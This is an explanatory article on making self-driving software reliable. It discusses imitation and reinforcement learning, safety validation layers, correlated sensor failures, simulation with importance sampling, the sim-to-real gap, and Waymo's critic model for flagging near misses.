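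A supervising driver can correct a model's drift more reliably than its mistakes in rare events, because many of those events are sudden. A driver-assistance product trained only by imitation could therefore still be too unreliable around pedestrians who appear without warning.

Another problem is that copying treats all departures from the recorded path alike. An error of 30 centimetres is harmless in an empty lane but can kill a cyclist, and training penalizes both errors equally unless engineers add a penalty for collisions.

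The usual open-loop tests can hide these problems. The model proposes a path for each recorded moment, and engineers measure how far it is from the path the human took. Each new moment starts where the human was, so the model's errors never build up. The results below are for nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes, and average the errors at one, two and three seconds.

| Model | Camera images | Average distance from the recorded path |
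|---|---|---|
| EMMA with extra Waymo training data | Yes | 0.29 m |
| EMMA | Yes | 0.32 m |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m |
| EMMA without Gemini's earlier training | Yes | 0.37 m |

Ego-MLP is a small network whose only input is how its own car has been moving, so it cannot detect anything around the car. Its average error on nuScenes was still within three centimetres of EMMA's, and lower than that of the EMMA version that did not start from Gemini's general training. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that extending the car's past motion solves many nuScenes scenes. Ego-MLP would hit the pedestrian behind the bus every time, but this would barely change its average error.

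Open-loop scores have some value, because Waymo's research on scaling found that models of the same type drove better in closed loop as their predictions improved. But an open-loop score doesn't measure how often a car would crash. EMMA's published planning results are all open-loop, so they can't confirm Dolgov's estimate of how far such a model is from driving without a supervisor, though they support his remark that it drives well in normal conditions.

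### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving in a simulator, addresses both problems because the model learns from the results of its own errors and can practise rare situations as often as needed. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit using over 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The models were given the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, so the experiment tested planning but not vision.

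The combined method trained the model to maximise

expected reward + *λ* × log-probability of the human driver's actions

The reward only penalised getting within about a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The constant *λ* sets how closely the model follows human behaviour. The model is guided by human examples where there are plenty and relies mostly on the reward where there are few.

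A classifier identified the hardest segments by predicting where one of Waymo's own planners would crash or nearly crash. All the models below trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A model fails if its car collides with something or leaves the road within the ten seconds.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
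| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combined method had 55% fewer failures than open-loop imitation, a gain of 0.35 nines. Across all segments it did no better than closed-loop imitation, possibly because imitation works well where examples are plentiful. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration because the reward did not encourage humanlike driving.

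Some of the improvement may come from caution, since the combined model covered 12% less ground than the human drivers. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety.

The choice of training data mattered almost as much as the reward. Open-loop imitation trained on all segments failed in 9.74% of the hardest test segments. Training it on only the hardest tenth cut that failure rate by 41%, without any reinforcement learning.

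None of these models was close to driving alone. At 20 mph, a failure rate of 2.81% per ten seconds is about one failure every two miles, more than five nines short of one per million miles. The simulator overstated the failure rate because other road users repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. In 15 of the 40 combined-model failures that the researchers examined, another road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording. But removing all such failures would gain only about 0.2 nines. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning helps most where imitation is weakest, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can supply the last few nines.

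More recent work uses reinforcement learning to train complete systems. Vanhoucke's 2025 slides describe a milder variant in which, after imitation training, people or software rank several of the model's proposed movements and further training favours the preferred ones. In his examples, a traffic model that had come too close to a pedestrian learned to yield. By 2026 Waymo was using reinforcement learning to train its driver in simulation, and its critic now examines tens of billions of simulated miles. Neither of the company's two technical posts gives failure rates with and without reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how many nines it has added.

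### Doing the absent driver's job

However well engineers train the model, it will sometimes choose a bad path or become unable to drive. Without a supervising driver, the car needs equipment to deal with both.

Waymo supplements its learned description of the scene with a structured one of objects, lanes and signs, which makes a bad path easier to catch. For example, a fairly simple calculation can detect that a proposed path crosses the place where the system expects a pedestrian to be. A system that only turned pixels into a path would have nothing to compare the path with.

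Dolgov told Collison about a Waymo in San Francisco that was edging around a bus partly blocking its lane. The car slowed down and moved further out for a pedestrian behind the bus whom neither the cameras nor the engineers could see. Its lidar had picked up a faint reflection of the person's moving feet from pulses that bounced under the bus. Dolgov thought it would be very difficult, though not impossible, to train a black box to do this by imitation alone. This is a single anecdote from an interested party, but it shows how a car can prepare for a hazard before a human could react to it.

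Waymo's onboard validation layer checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is itself partly learned. As with a supervising driver, the rate of uncaught failures is *F* × *m*, where *m* is now the share of bad paths that the layer lets through.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of a similar layer on a learned planner in simulation. The layer rejected paths that left the road, hit an obstacle, came too close to another road user or required impossibly sharp steering, and used a safer path instead. It reduced collisions by 95%, which adds 1.3 nines, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

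A validation layer also has a great advantage over a human supervisor because it doesn't get bored when errors are rare. It checks every path equally carefully, whether the model produces one bad path per 1,000 miles or one per million. Bainbridge's irony therefore doesn't apply to it, and better driving software translates more directly into fewer crashes.

But if a validation layer relies on the same list of objects as the driving model, it will approve a path straight through a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Waymo calls its layer independent, yet it describes a foundation model in which the same decoder generates paths and produces signals for validating them. The company doesn't explain how much the layer shares with the driving model. A collision figure like SafetyNet's may therefore be too optimistic for failures that begin with perception.

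The driver's other job is to take over when something breaks. Without a driver, the car needs a backup computer and brake circuit so that it can still reach a safe stop if one fails. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) reports that Waymo and General Motors both described duplicating every critical subsystem, though they gave little detail about how the car handles disagreements between duplicates. It also recommends that a car stop if its safety supervisor fails, even if the main driving software still works, because nothing would be checking its path.

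### Two channels and their shared failures

Duplication can, in theory, greatly reduce failures, because two independent channels that each miss a pedestrian with probability *p* both miss with probability *p*². Weast (2020), at Intel, argued for this approach in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, imagining one channel that could drive safely with cameras alone and another that could do so with radar and lidar. He calculated that if each goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, the pair goes 100 million hours. That is 2,000 times the 50,000 hours he gives for a human driver, although he writes 10,000 times. His calculation treats any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, so counting by encounter is cleaner.

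Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, worked out what happens when the errors are not independent. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two channels' failures, then for small *p*

chance that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Dividing by *p* gives *ρ* + *p*, the chance that the second channel fails when the first one has. This is the second channel's miss rate, defined the same way as a supervising driver's. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who step out from behind a bus.

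| Correlation between failures | Both miss the pedestrian once in | Nines the second channel adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million encounters | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 50 million | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 17,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of two sensing channels, which would be negligible in most research, removes half of the nines that the second channel would otherwise add. The second channel then adds as much reliability as a driver who misses 1% of the software's failures.

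Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the failures of pairs of small networks that classified letters or simple photographs. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation somewhat, while using different network designs hardly changed it. A special training objective could force it to zero, but each network then made more mistakes. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further but not nearly enough. These networks failed on around a tenth or more of their images, and some of those images were probably hard for any network, so the results are weak evidence about cameras and radar on a real car. They do show that we can't assume separate networks will fail independently.

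Low correlation is also hard to prove. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving it requires about as much data as testing the pair of channels directly, which here means hundreds of millions of encounters.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how engineers can at least look for shared failures in real data. The method runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and sorts each object by whether both, one or neither detected it. If the share of objects that both miss is higher than the product of their separate miss rates, the detectors have a common weakness.

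Shared causes are easy to find once someone looks for them.

- *Weather and road surface.* *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car that is supposed to brake to a safe stop if its steering control fails. On a slippery road, the ice that defeats the steering also weakens the brakes, so the backup fails when the car needs it.
- *Calibration.* *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that an error in the recorded positions of the sensors can shift objects to the wrong place while every sensor still appears healthy.
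- *Software.* According to the same paper, a delay or a frozen frame can corrupt the data before the system combines it, and extra sensors don't help with that.

Combining channels also trades missed objects against false alarms. A car that brakes whenever either channel detects something will miss little but will also brake for every false alarm from either one. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars (2017)* proposed three channels and a majority vote. If each channel is wrong with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3*cp*², because three pairs of channels could fail together. The factor *c* allows for some dependence between channels. This limit applies to both misses and false alarms. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and full independence, the vote would miss about one pedestrian in 33 million.

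Unlike both of these approaches, Waymo's main driving system combines the data from all its sensors into one view of the world, rather than forming a separate view from each sensor and comparing them, Dolgov told Collison. In Weast's terms, this design has redundancy without independence. Combining the data should make each detection more reliable, because radar can contribute when fog obscures the cameras' view, but nobody can calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of the sensors.

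### The case for purer end-to-end models

Some of Waymo's competitors think a single network can do without much of this structure. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar.

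The competitors have good arguments. Any list of objects that engineers design leaves out something that a network working directly from images can use, such as the posture of a person about to step off a kerb. Hwang and colleagues add that fixed interfaces between modules may adapt poorly to new surroundings. EMMA supports the competitors' view, because it outperformed MotionLM with cameras alone and needed none of the labelled objects and maps. Waymo has also moved in this direction by replacing many specialised modules with a few large models, and says the old arrangement became impossible to maintain.

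Waymo can reasonably answer the objection about lost information, because its structured description doesn't replace the learned one. The remaining drawback is that engineers have to define and maintain the structure, which a competitor with enough data might avoid.

End-to-end models also don't have to share the weaknesses of imitation. A company can train a pixels-to-path network with reinforcement learning if it can afford to simulate the images, and it can add a separate safety check after the network. EMMA became better at planning, detecting objects and mapping lanes when it learned all three together, so a single network can produce much of the structured information that a check needs. For driverless cars, Dolgov's argument rules out only a model that was trained purely by imitation and has no separate safety check.

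Tesla's two million driverless miles are evidence that end-to-end driving with cameras alone has come much further than EMMA's published results could show, although Axios doesn't say what other safety checks the cars have. Thirumalai gave no failure rates for the systems Waymo rejected, so it is unclear whether they fell short of the company's standard by one nine or by several.

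## Simulators: testing and training on events too rare to wait for

To prove driverless software reliable enough with pedestrians who step out from behind a bus, engineers need 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take about 300 million miles of driving on the road. A simulator can skip the miles in between. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, all 30,000 take 83 hours on one computer running at normal speed, or less than an hour on 100 computers. Engineers can repeat the test whenever they change the software, and they can use the same encounters to train it by reinforcement learning. But the result is useful only if the software drives in the simulator as it would on the road.

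### What a simulator has to contain

A driving simulator combines a scene (the road layout, buildings, traffic lights and weather), other road users, a model of the car's sensors and a model of its physics. In closed-loop simulation, these interact many times a second:

1. The simulator gives the driving software the data that the car's sensors would produce at that moment.
2. The software returns a path, or steering and braking commands.
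3. The physics model calculates how the car moves, given its speed, weight and grip on the road.
4. The other road users react to what the car has done.
5. The simulator updates the scene and produces the next set of sensor data.

The easiest way to add other road users to a simulation is to replay a recording of a real drive. This works until the simulated car does something it didn't do in the recording. Suppose a new version of the software brakes for a pedestrian one second earlier than the old one. The recorded car behind still brakes when it did before, so it may rear-end the simulated car, a crash that probably wouldn't happen on the road. Replay can also hide a danger. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the old version merge, that driver will slow down for the new version too, even if it merges in a way nobody could have expected.

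The recorded sensor data also no longer match what the simulated car's sensors would pick up once it leaves the recorded path. A camera one metre to the left would show part of the street behind the bus that the original camera never captured. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not react to the car.

### Objects or sensor data

A simulator can present the world to the driving software in two ways. An object simulator supplies a list of road users, lanes and signals with their positions, in place of camera and lidar data. This takes little computing, and an engineer can move a pedestrian by changing two numbers. A sensor simulator generates the camera images and lidar readings, which takes much more computing but also tests whether the software detects the pedestrian.

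A network that turns images directly into a path can't take a list of objects as input, so it needs simulated sensor data. Ludwig told Latent Space that reinforcement learning on such networks is worthwhile only if the simulation is fast and cheap enough to run at scale. Purer end-to-end models therefore make simulation more demanding, even though the car itself doesn't run it.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between detail and speed with two open driving systems. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The detailed simulator produced lidar data and modelled the car's physics closely. The simple one gave the software everybody's exact position and approximated the car's movement, but ran 1.8 times as fast. In a motorway scenario with a different pair of simulators, the simple one was four times as fast.

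The simple and detailed simulators sometimes gave different results for whether a test ended in a failure. A failure that appears only in the simple simulator wastes engineers' time, but one that appears only in the detailed simulator is more serious, because anyone using the simple one would miss it. Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of tests in both and trained a classifier to predict when the results would match. They used the simple simulator only for tests where the classifier predicted a match. In the same computing time, they found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as with the detailed simulator alone.

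Waymo also combines the two approaches, for similar reasons. Simulating its structured description of the scene takes little compute, and Waymo can generate sensor data from that description when a test needs them. In one published example, engineers take the layout of a real street, set the weather and time of day with a text prompt, and generate matching camera and lidar data. As with its driving models, Waymo trains smaller versions of its simulation models, because the largest need too much compute to run over hundreds of millions of miles.

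A Waymo in San Francisco detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus from lidar reflections under the bus. A simulator that simply gives the software a list of objects would make it look worse than it is if the list left out the pedestrian, and better than it is if the list included them. Only a sensor simulator that reproduces those faint reflections can test this ability or train a model to use it.

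### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a sensor simulator called the Waymo World Model. A world model is a neural network that has learned how scenes change over time and in response to actions. Waymo started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, in the form its cars' sensors would deliver.

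Training a simulator on general videos first is meant to help it simulate rare events. Most driving simulators are trained only on their owner's recordings, so they have few or no examples of situations the owner's fleet hasn't encountered. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus.

Engineers can control the model in three ways.

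- *Driving actions.* They can take a recorded drive and give the car a different route or different commands. If a Waymo gave way to another car, for example, they can check whether it could safely have gone first.
- *Scene layout.* They can change the road and the traffic lights, and choose where other road users are and what they do.
- *Language.* They can use a written instruction to change the weather or the time of day, or to create a whole scene.

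A simulator could turn a recording of an ordinary bus stop into thousands of tests, with a pedestrian appearing at different moments and moving at different speeds, in daylight, rain or snow.

The main alternative is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. Waymo says this method breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the simulator has no data on what the car would see there. The World Model generates plausible imagery for the missing views. This keeps the images consistent, but the invented parts of the street may differ from the real ones.

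The model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations that include lidar data, so Waymo can use footage from places where its cars have never driven. Waymo considers these its most realistic simulations because they start from actual footage. Long scenes are harder to simulate because they take more computation and their quality tends to become unstable. Waymo has a more efficient version of the model for long scenes and has demonstrated it on busy streets and a freeway.

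Waymo's announcement gives demonstrations but doesn't report how closely the car's behaviour in the model matches its behaviour on the road. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the company says internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date. Realism would be hardest to check for the rare events that make the model attractive. Without lidar recordings from a flooded street full of furniture, for example, engineers have nothing to compare the simulated readings with.

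### Measuring a one-in-a-million failure

Scale alone can make a simulator useful. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles. If pedestrians stepped out from behind buses as often as in the running example, ten billion miles would contain a million such encounters. Software that fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters would fail about 100 times, which is enough to measure its failure rate fairly well.

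In general, if a failure has probability *p* per run, the relative error after *n* runs is about

1/√(*np*)

so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, that means 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, these add up to 32 years of simulated driving for one measurement of one scenario.

Engineers can shorten the test by making the dangerous conditions more common and then correcting the results, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the software fails only when the person behind the bus is a running child and low sun is shining into the cameras. If each condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the two are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. The simulator can make each condition 100 times more common, so they coincide once in 100 runs. Failures are then 10,000 times too frequent, so engineers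 count each one as 1/10,000 of a failure.

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs needed | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Simulated time | 32 years | 28 hours |
| Failures expected | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Without the weights, the second test would make the software appear to fail in 1% of encounters. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises public benchmarks for this kind of omission. The CARLA Leaderboard, for example, adds up failures in ordinary and critical tests without relating the mix of tests to how often such situations occur on real roads.

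In traffic, the simulator can change the odds at every moment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the general formula for the weight of a run:

*W* = product over all time steps of *P*(action)/*q*(action)

Here *P* is the probability that real road users would act this way in the situation, and *q* is the probability of the same action in the simulator. If simulated drivers cut in 50 times more often than real drivers do, each cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 1/50. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

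The figure of 10,000 runs is for the ideal case, in which every failure has the same weight. In practice, the simulator makes some failures more common than others. Suppose the software has a second fault, also with a probability of one in a million, that is unrelated to running children or low sun. The altered simulator would produce it no more often than before, so 10,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is about half the true failure rate. If the second fault does appear, it has a weight of about one, and the estimate is roughly 50 times too high. The method is correct on average, but a single test can be badly wrong if engineers misjudge what is dangerous.

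### From the *Nature* study to recent tests

In the best-known demonstration of the method, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test. Most simulated drivers behaved normally, but at certain moments a selected one made a dangerous move, with a probability that a neural network had learned. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the related task of finding crashes, because almost nothing in the training data was dangerous. The training worked after Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the steps.

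In their basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway.

| | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate within the precision of the test. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common, which would ideally have cut the number of tests needed by the same factor. The actual reduction was 2,100-fold, about a tenth of the ideal, because some crashes carried much more weight than others. That still more than offsets the extra testing needed for three more nines. At a busy German roundabout, the reduction was about 2,400-fold.

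Liu, Wang and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Feng's, later applied the approach to a complete simulated town in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated that it would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers.

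The simulations also revealed faults that nobody had set out to test for. At a small roundabout, Autoware froze if another car edged in at one particular position, and its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, it stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting what other cars would do. The crash rate covers only Autoware's decisions, since the researchers gave it the exact positions of all road users. Perception errors would probably raise the rate.

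Autoware is far from a commercial product, and rare failures are harder to find in better software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to test a planner for self-driving trucks. A car cut in ahead of the truck, and the simulator added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, 2,000 runs took 26 hours and produced no crashes.

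The researchers then trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and tested them on 300 more. One used reinforcement learning to look for errors that cause a collision and succeeded in 94.6% of the runs, but the errors it chose were very unlikely and tended to follow the same pattern. The other, a diffusion model like those that generate images, caused only nine collisions, but with more varied and far more likely errors. Each collision cost about 2 cents in computing with the first method and 52 cents with the second.

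These searches find faults for engineers to fix, but they don't measure how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues based the size of the errors on a safety specification rather than on measurements of real sensors. The 2,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670 for errors of that kind.

A third approach, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. Engineers first estimate how often the car comes within five metres of the pedestrian, then how often those runs come within three metres, and so on until contact. Six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give an overall probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with a 10% error takes about 32,000 runs in the ideal case. In a survey of industry practice, *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers said they already used such techniques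 but had trouble with scenarios that have very many variables.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of these methods reduce the error that comes from having too few runs, but neither they nor more runs can correct a wrong assumption in the simulator. The example of the running child assumes that running children and low sun occur independently, which is doubtful because children leave school in the afternoon, when the winter sun is low. If 1 in 10 of the running children appears in low sun, instead of 1 in 1,000, the software fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is two nines worse than the estimate.

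Engineers can tune a simulator to match real crash records. In Liu and colleagues' simulated town, drivers sometimes briefly overlook a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often different kinds of human error occurred until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match is limited evidence that the simulator is realistic, because the researchers had tuned it to reproduce crash statistics. A stronger test would be to predict the crash rate in another city before looking at its records.

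Making simulated traffic more dangerous can also make it less realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes such biases in existing simulators, in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often different situations occur. For example, real drivers usually notice the danger at some point and brake or swerve. If simulated drivers don't, the driving software may fail tests based on situations it would never face on the road. The paper's own simulator, CrashSim, looks up similar real crashes to guide the scenarios it generates.

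Missing physics is harder to notice. Ludwig gave Latent Space an example from humanoid robots, whose motors overheat. If the simulator doesn't include temperature, reinforcement learning will find movements that work in simulation but burn out the real robot's motors. A simulator therefore has to be more accurate for training than for testing, because the model will learn to exploit any error that earns it a reward. A driving model trained among simulated drivers who always give way would learn to cut in.

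Simulators can also miss situations nobody has imagined. If a fault appears only in a situation the simulator never generates, its measured failure rate is zero. A world model trained on millions of videos should reduce this problem, since it can produce things Waymo's cars have never recorded. It can't eliminate it, because someone still has to request the situation or let the model generate enough random ones, and then estimate how common each is. Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't cover every random hazard.

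### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies the term to sensor data, the behaviour of road users, vehicle dynamics and timing, so a simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) checks vehicle physics alone by sending identical commands to a real and a simulated car and comparing how tightly they turn. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) isolates the effect of generated images by changing only the sensor simulator.

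For the behaviour of road users, the main public benchmark is Waymo's. Waymo's *Sim Agents* gives the simulator one second of recorded traffic and asks for 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. It then checks how probable the real outcome was, judging by those 32 versions. The score combines speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between road users, and whether they stay on the road and obey traffic lights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports these results:

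| Simulated road users | Realism score | Average distance of the closest version from reality |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody keeps the same speed and direction | 0.40 | 7.5 m |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.70 | 1.9 m |
| The paper's own model, CNeVA | 0.71 | 1.8 m |

Even real traffic would not score 1, because people can do several different things in the same situation. SUMO, the rule-based traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues used in their track tests, scored 0.65 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Learned simulators score higher, but SUMO takes less computing power to run and is easier to understand.

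CNeVA trails the leading models mostly in collisions and in driving off the road, two of the things that matter most for safety. But engineers can adjust how its simulated road users behave, which the leading models don't allow. Importance sampling needs that sort of control, so the most realistic road users may not be the most useful.

The benchmark is also a poor test of rare events. Its 32 versions of each scene are too few to show whether a one-in-a-million action occurs at the right rate. It also leaves out road users who appear after the first moment, so a pedestrian hidden behind the bus at the start would never step out. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only selected road users, and adds collision and traffic-violation rates for all moving road users.

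Waabi, a company that develops driverless trucks, measures the whole simulator at once. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that matching overall statistics is not enough. A truck could brake hard equally often in both worlds, but in simulation because it imagines pedestrians in a crowd and on the road because it mistakes bits of tyre for obstacles. Waabi therefore uses paired tests. It drives a real situation, recreates it in the simulator with the same road users, weather and light, and lets the same software drive again. The score is

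realism = (1 − average relative distance between the two paths) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%. The published examples, in which the truck changes lanes, takes an exit or makes room for merging traffic, scored between 99.0% and 99.8%.

This is a better test than comparing statistics, but a score of 99.7% doesn't mean two and a half nines of reliability. Urtasun doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, an error of 0.3% over ten seconds at 65 mph is almost 90 centimetres, which can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. An average can also hide rare disagreements. A simulator that was perfect in 997 tests and completely wrong in three would also score 99.7%, and those three could be the dangerous ones. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of the driving-software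 company Wayve, called the result strong but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

Paired tests have another use that doesn't require a perfect simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines a small number of real events with many simulated ones:

estimate = real average + *c* × (average of all simulated events − average of the simulated events that have a real partner)

The constant *c* depends on how closely the real and simulated results are correlated. If the simulator is always too optimistic by the same amount, the error cancels out. With plenty of simulated events, each real event is worth about five at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. The researchers tried this on an end-to-end driving system, using measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane. The method helps much less with crashes, because a company needs some real crashes before it can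 measure the correlation.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models was "the ultimate in hubris". Her objection applies to a company that checks one model only against another. Paired tests resolve it for ordinary driving by comparing the simulator with the road, but there is little or no road data on crashes and tornadoes to compare. Waymo replied to the critics by pointing to its safety record, which is good evidence that its cars are safe but doesn't show whether the simulator predicted the right failure rates.

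Waymo itself has written that no amount of simulation, or of driving with a test driver, can replicate what the car encounters when it is fully in charge. The company has an interest in saying so, because it has far more driverless miles than its American competitors. But the claim is plausible, because people may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel, for instance by stepping in front of it because they trust it to stop. A simulator whose road users were trained only on traffic around human drivers would have no examples of this, and engineers would find out how common it is only after the first cars had driven without a human driver.

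## Critics: finding and judging the driving that matters

A simulator can produce ten billion miles of driving, but at 20 mph one person would need about 57,000 years to watch it all. Waymo uses a model called the critic to do most of the reviewing of driving both on the road and in simulation. The critic has three functions.

- *Searching.* The critic goes through the fleet's logs, now more than four million miles a week, and picks out events worth a closer look.
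- *Grading.* It judges how well the software drove, so that engineers can compare versions. According to Waymo, it covers safety and traffic law, but also how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes.
- *Rewarding.* The grade serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

As with its other models, Waymo uses a smaller version of the critic for this volume of driving. Simple calculations on the structured description of the scene can replace learned judgement for some of the grading, such as checking whether the car was speeding or passed too close to a cyclist.

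### One event through the cycle

Suppose a Waymo brakes late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, and stops half a metre short. Waymo has described how it uses such events to improve the software:

1. The critic flags the event in the log, perhaps because of the hard braking and the small gap.
2. Waymo generates a better behaviour for the same situation. Here the car might slow to 15 mph before it reaches the bus.
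3. Engineers add the better behaviour to the training data and retrain the driving model.
4. The new version drives the scene in the simulator, and the critic checks that the problem is gone.
5. If Waymo's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, the company releases the new version to the fleet.

Waymo calls this the outer loop. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the simulator, which needs no real car. The outer loop is slower, but it can bring in situations the simulator never generated.

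The critic has become more important as the source of the data has changed. Waymo used to train mainly on recordings of people driving, which are mostly worth copying. Its driverless cars now produce far more data than its human drivers, and a model that copied all of that driverless data would also copy its own mistakes.

### What a supervising driver marks

A driver-assistance company's customers do part of this work. When a driver takes over, the takeover flags a possible error and records what the driver did instead, which covers the first two steps of Waymo's cycle. This supports Dolgov's remark to Collison that driver assistance may not need a critic.

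The marks are noisy, though. In the earlier example, drivers intervene every 500 miles, and one intervention in 100 prevents a crash. At that rate, a fleet driving 20 million miles a day, about what Tesla's customers were driving with FSD in early 2026, would produce 40,000 interventions a day, of which only 400 would prevent a crash. The company therefore needs a model that searches the logs for those 400, even if it never uses such a model as a reward.

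Takeover records also miss many errors. A driver who doesn't notice the car passing too close to a cyclist won't take over, so the error goes unrecorded. If a driver takes over before every difficult junction, the software never attempts those junctions, and the records contain no failures to learn from. After any takeover, only a simulation like the ones Waymo ran for its test operators around Phoenix can show what the software would have done next.

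### Forty near misses and four thousand false alarms

A driverless fleet has no takeovers to search, and serious events are rare. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and has one serious near miss per 100,000 miles, or 40 a week. If the critic finds all 40 but also raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, it produces 4,000 false alarms a week, and only about 1% of its flags (40 of 4,040) are real.

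This critic correctly classifies 99.9% of uneventful miles, which is three nines. But near misses are so rare that it would need five nines (99.999%) for half of its flags to be correct.

If a person takes five minutes to check a flag, checking them all takes 337 hours a week, the work of eight or nine full-time employees. A large company can afford that, but it can also reduce the work in two ways. The critic can rank its flags by severity, so people check only the top of the list. Or a second, slower model can examine every flag and discard most of the false ones. The table assumes the top 400 flags include 36 of the 40 near misses, and the second model keeps 95% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones.

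| What people review | Near misses | False alarms | Share that are real | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 40 | 4,000 | 1% | 337 |
| The 400 highest-ranked flags | 36 | 364 | 9% | 33 |
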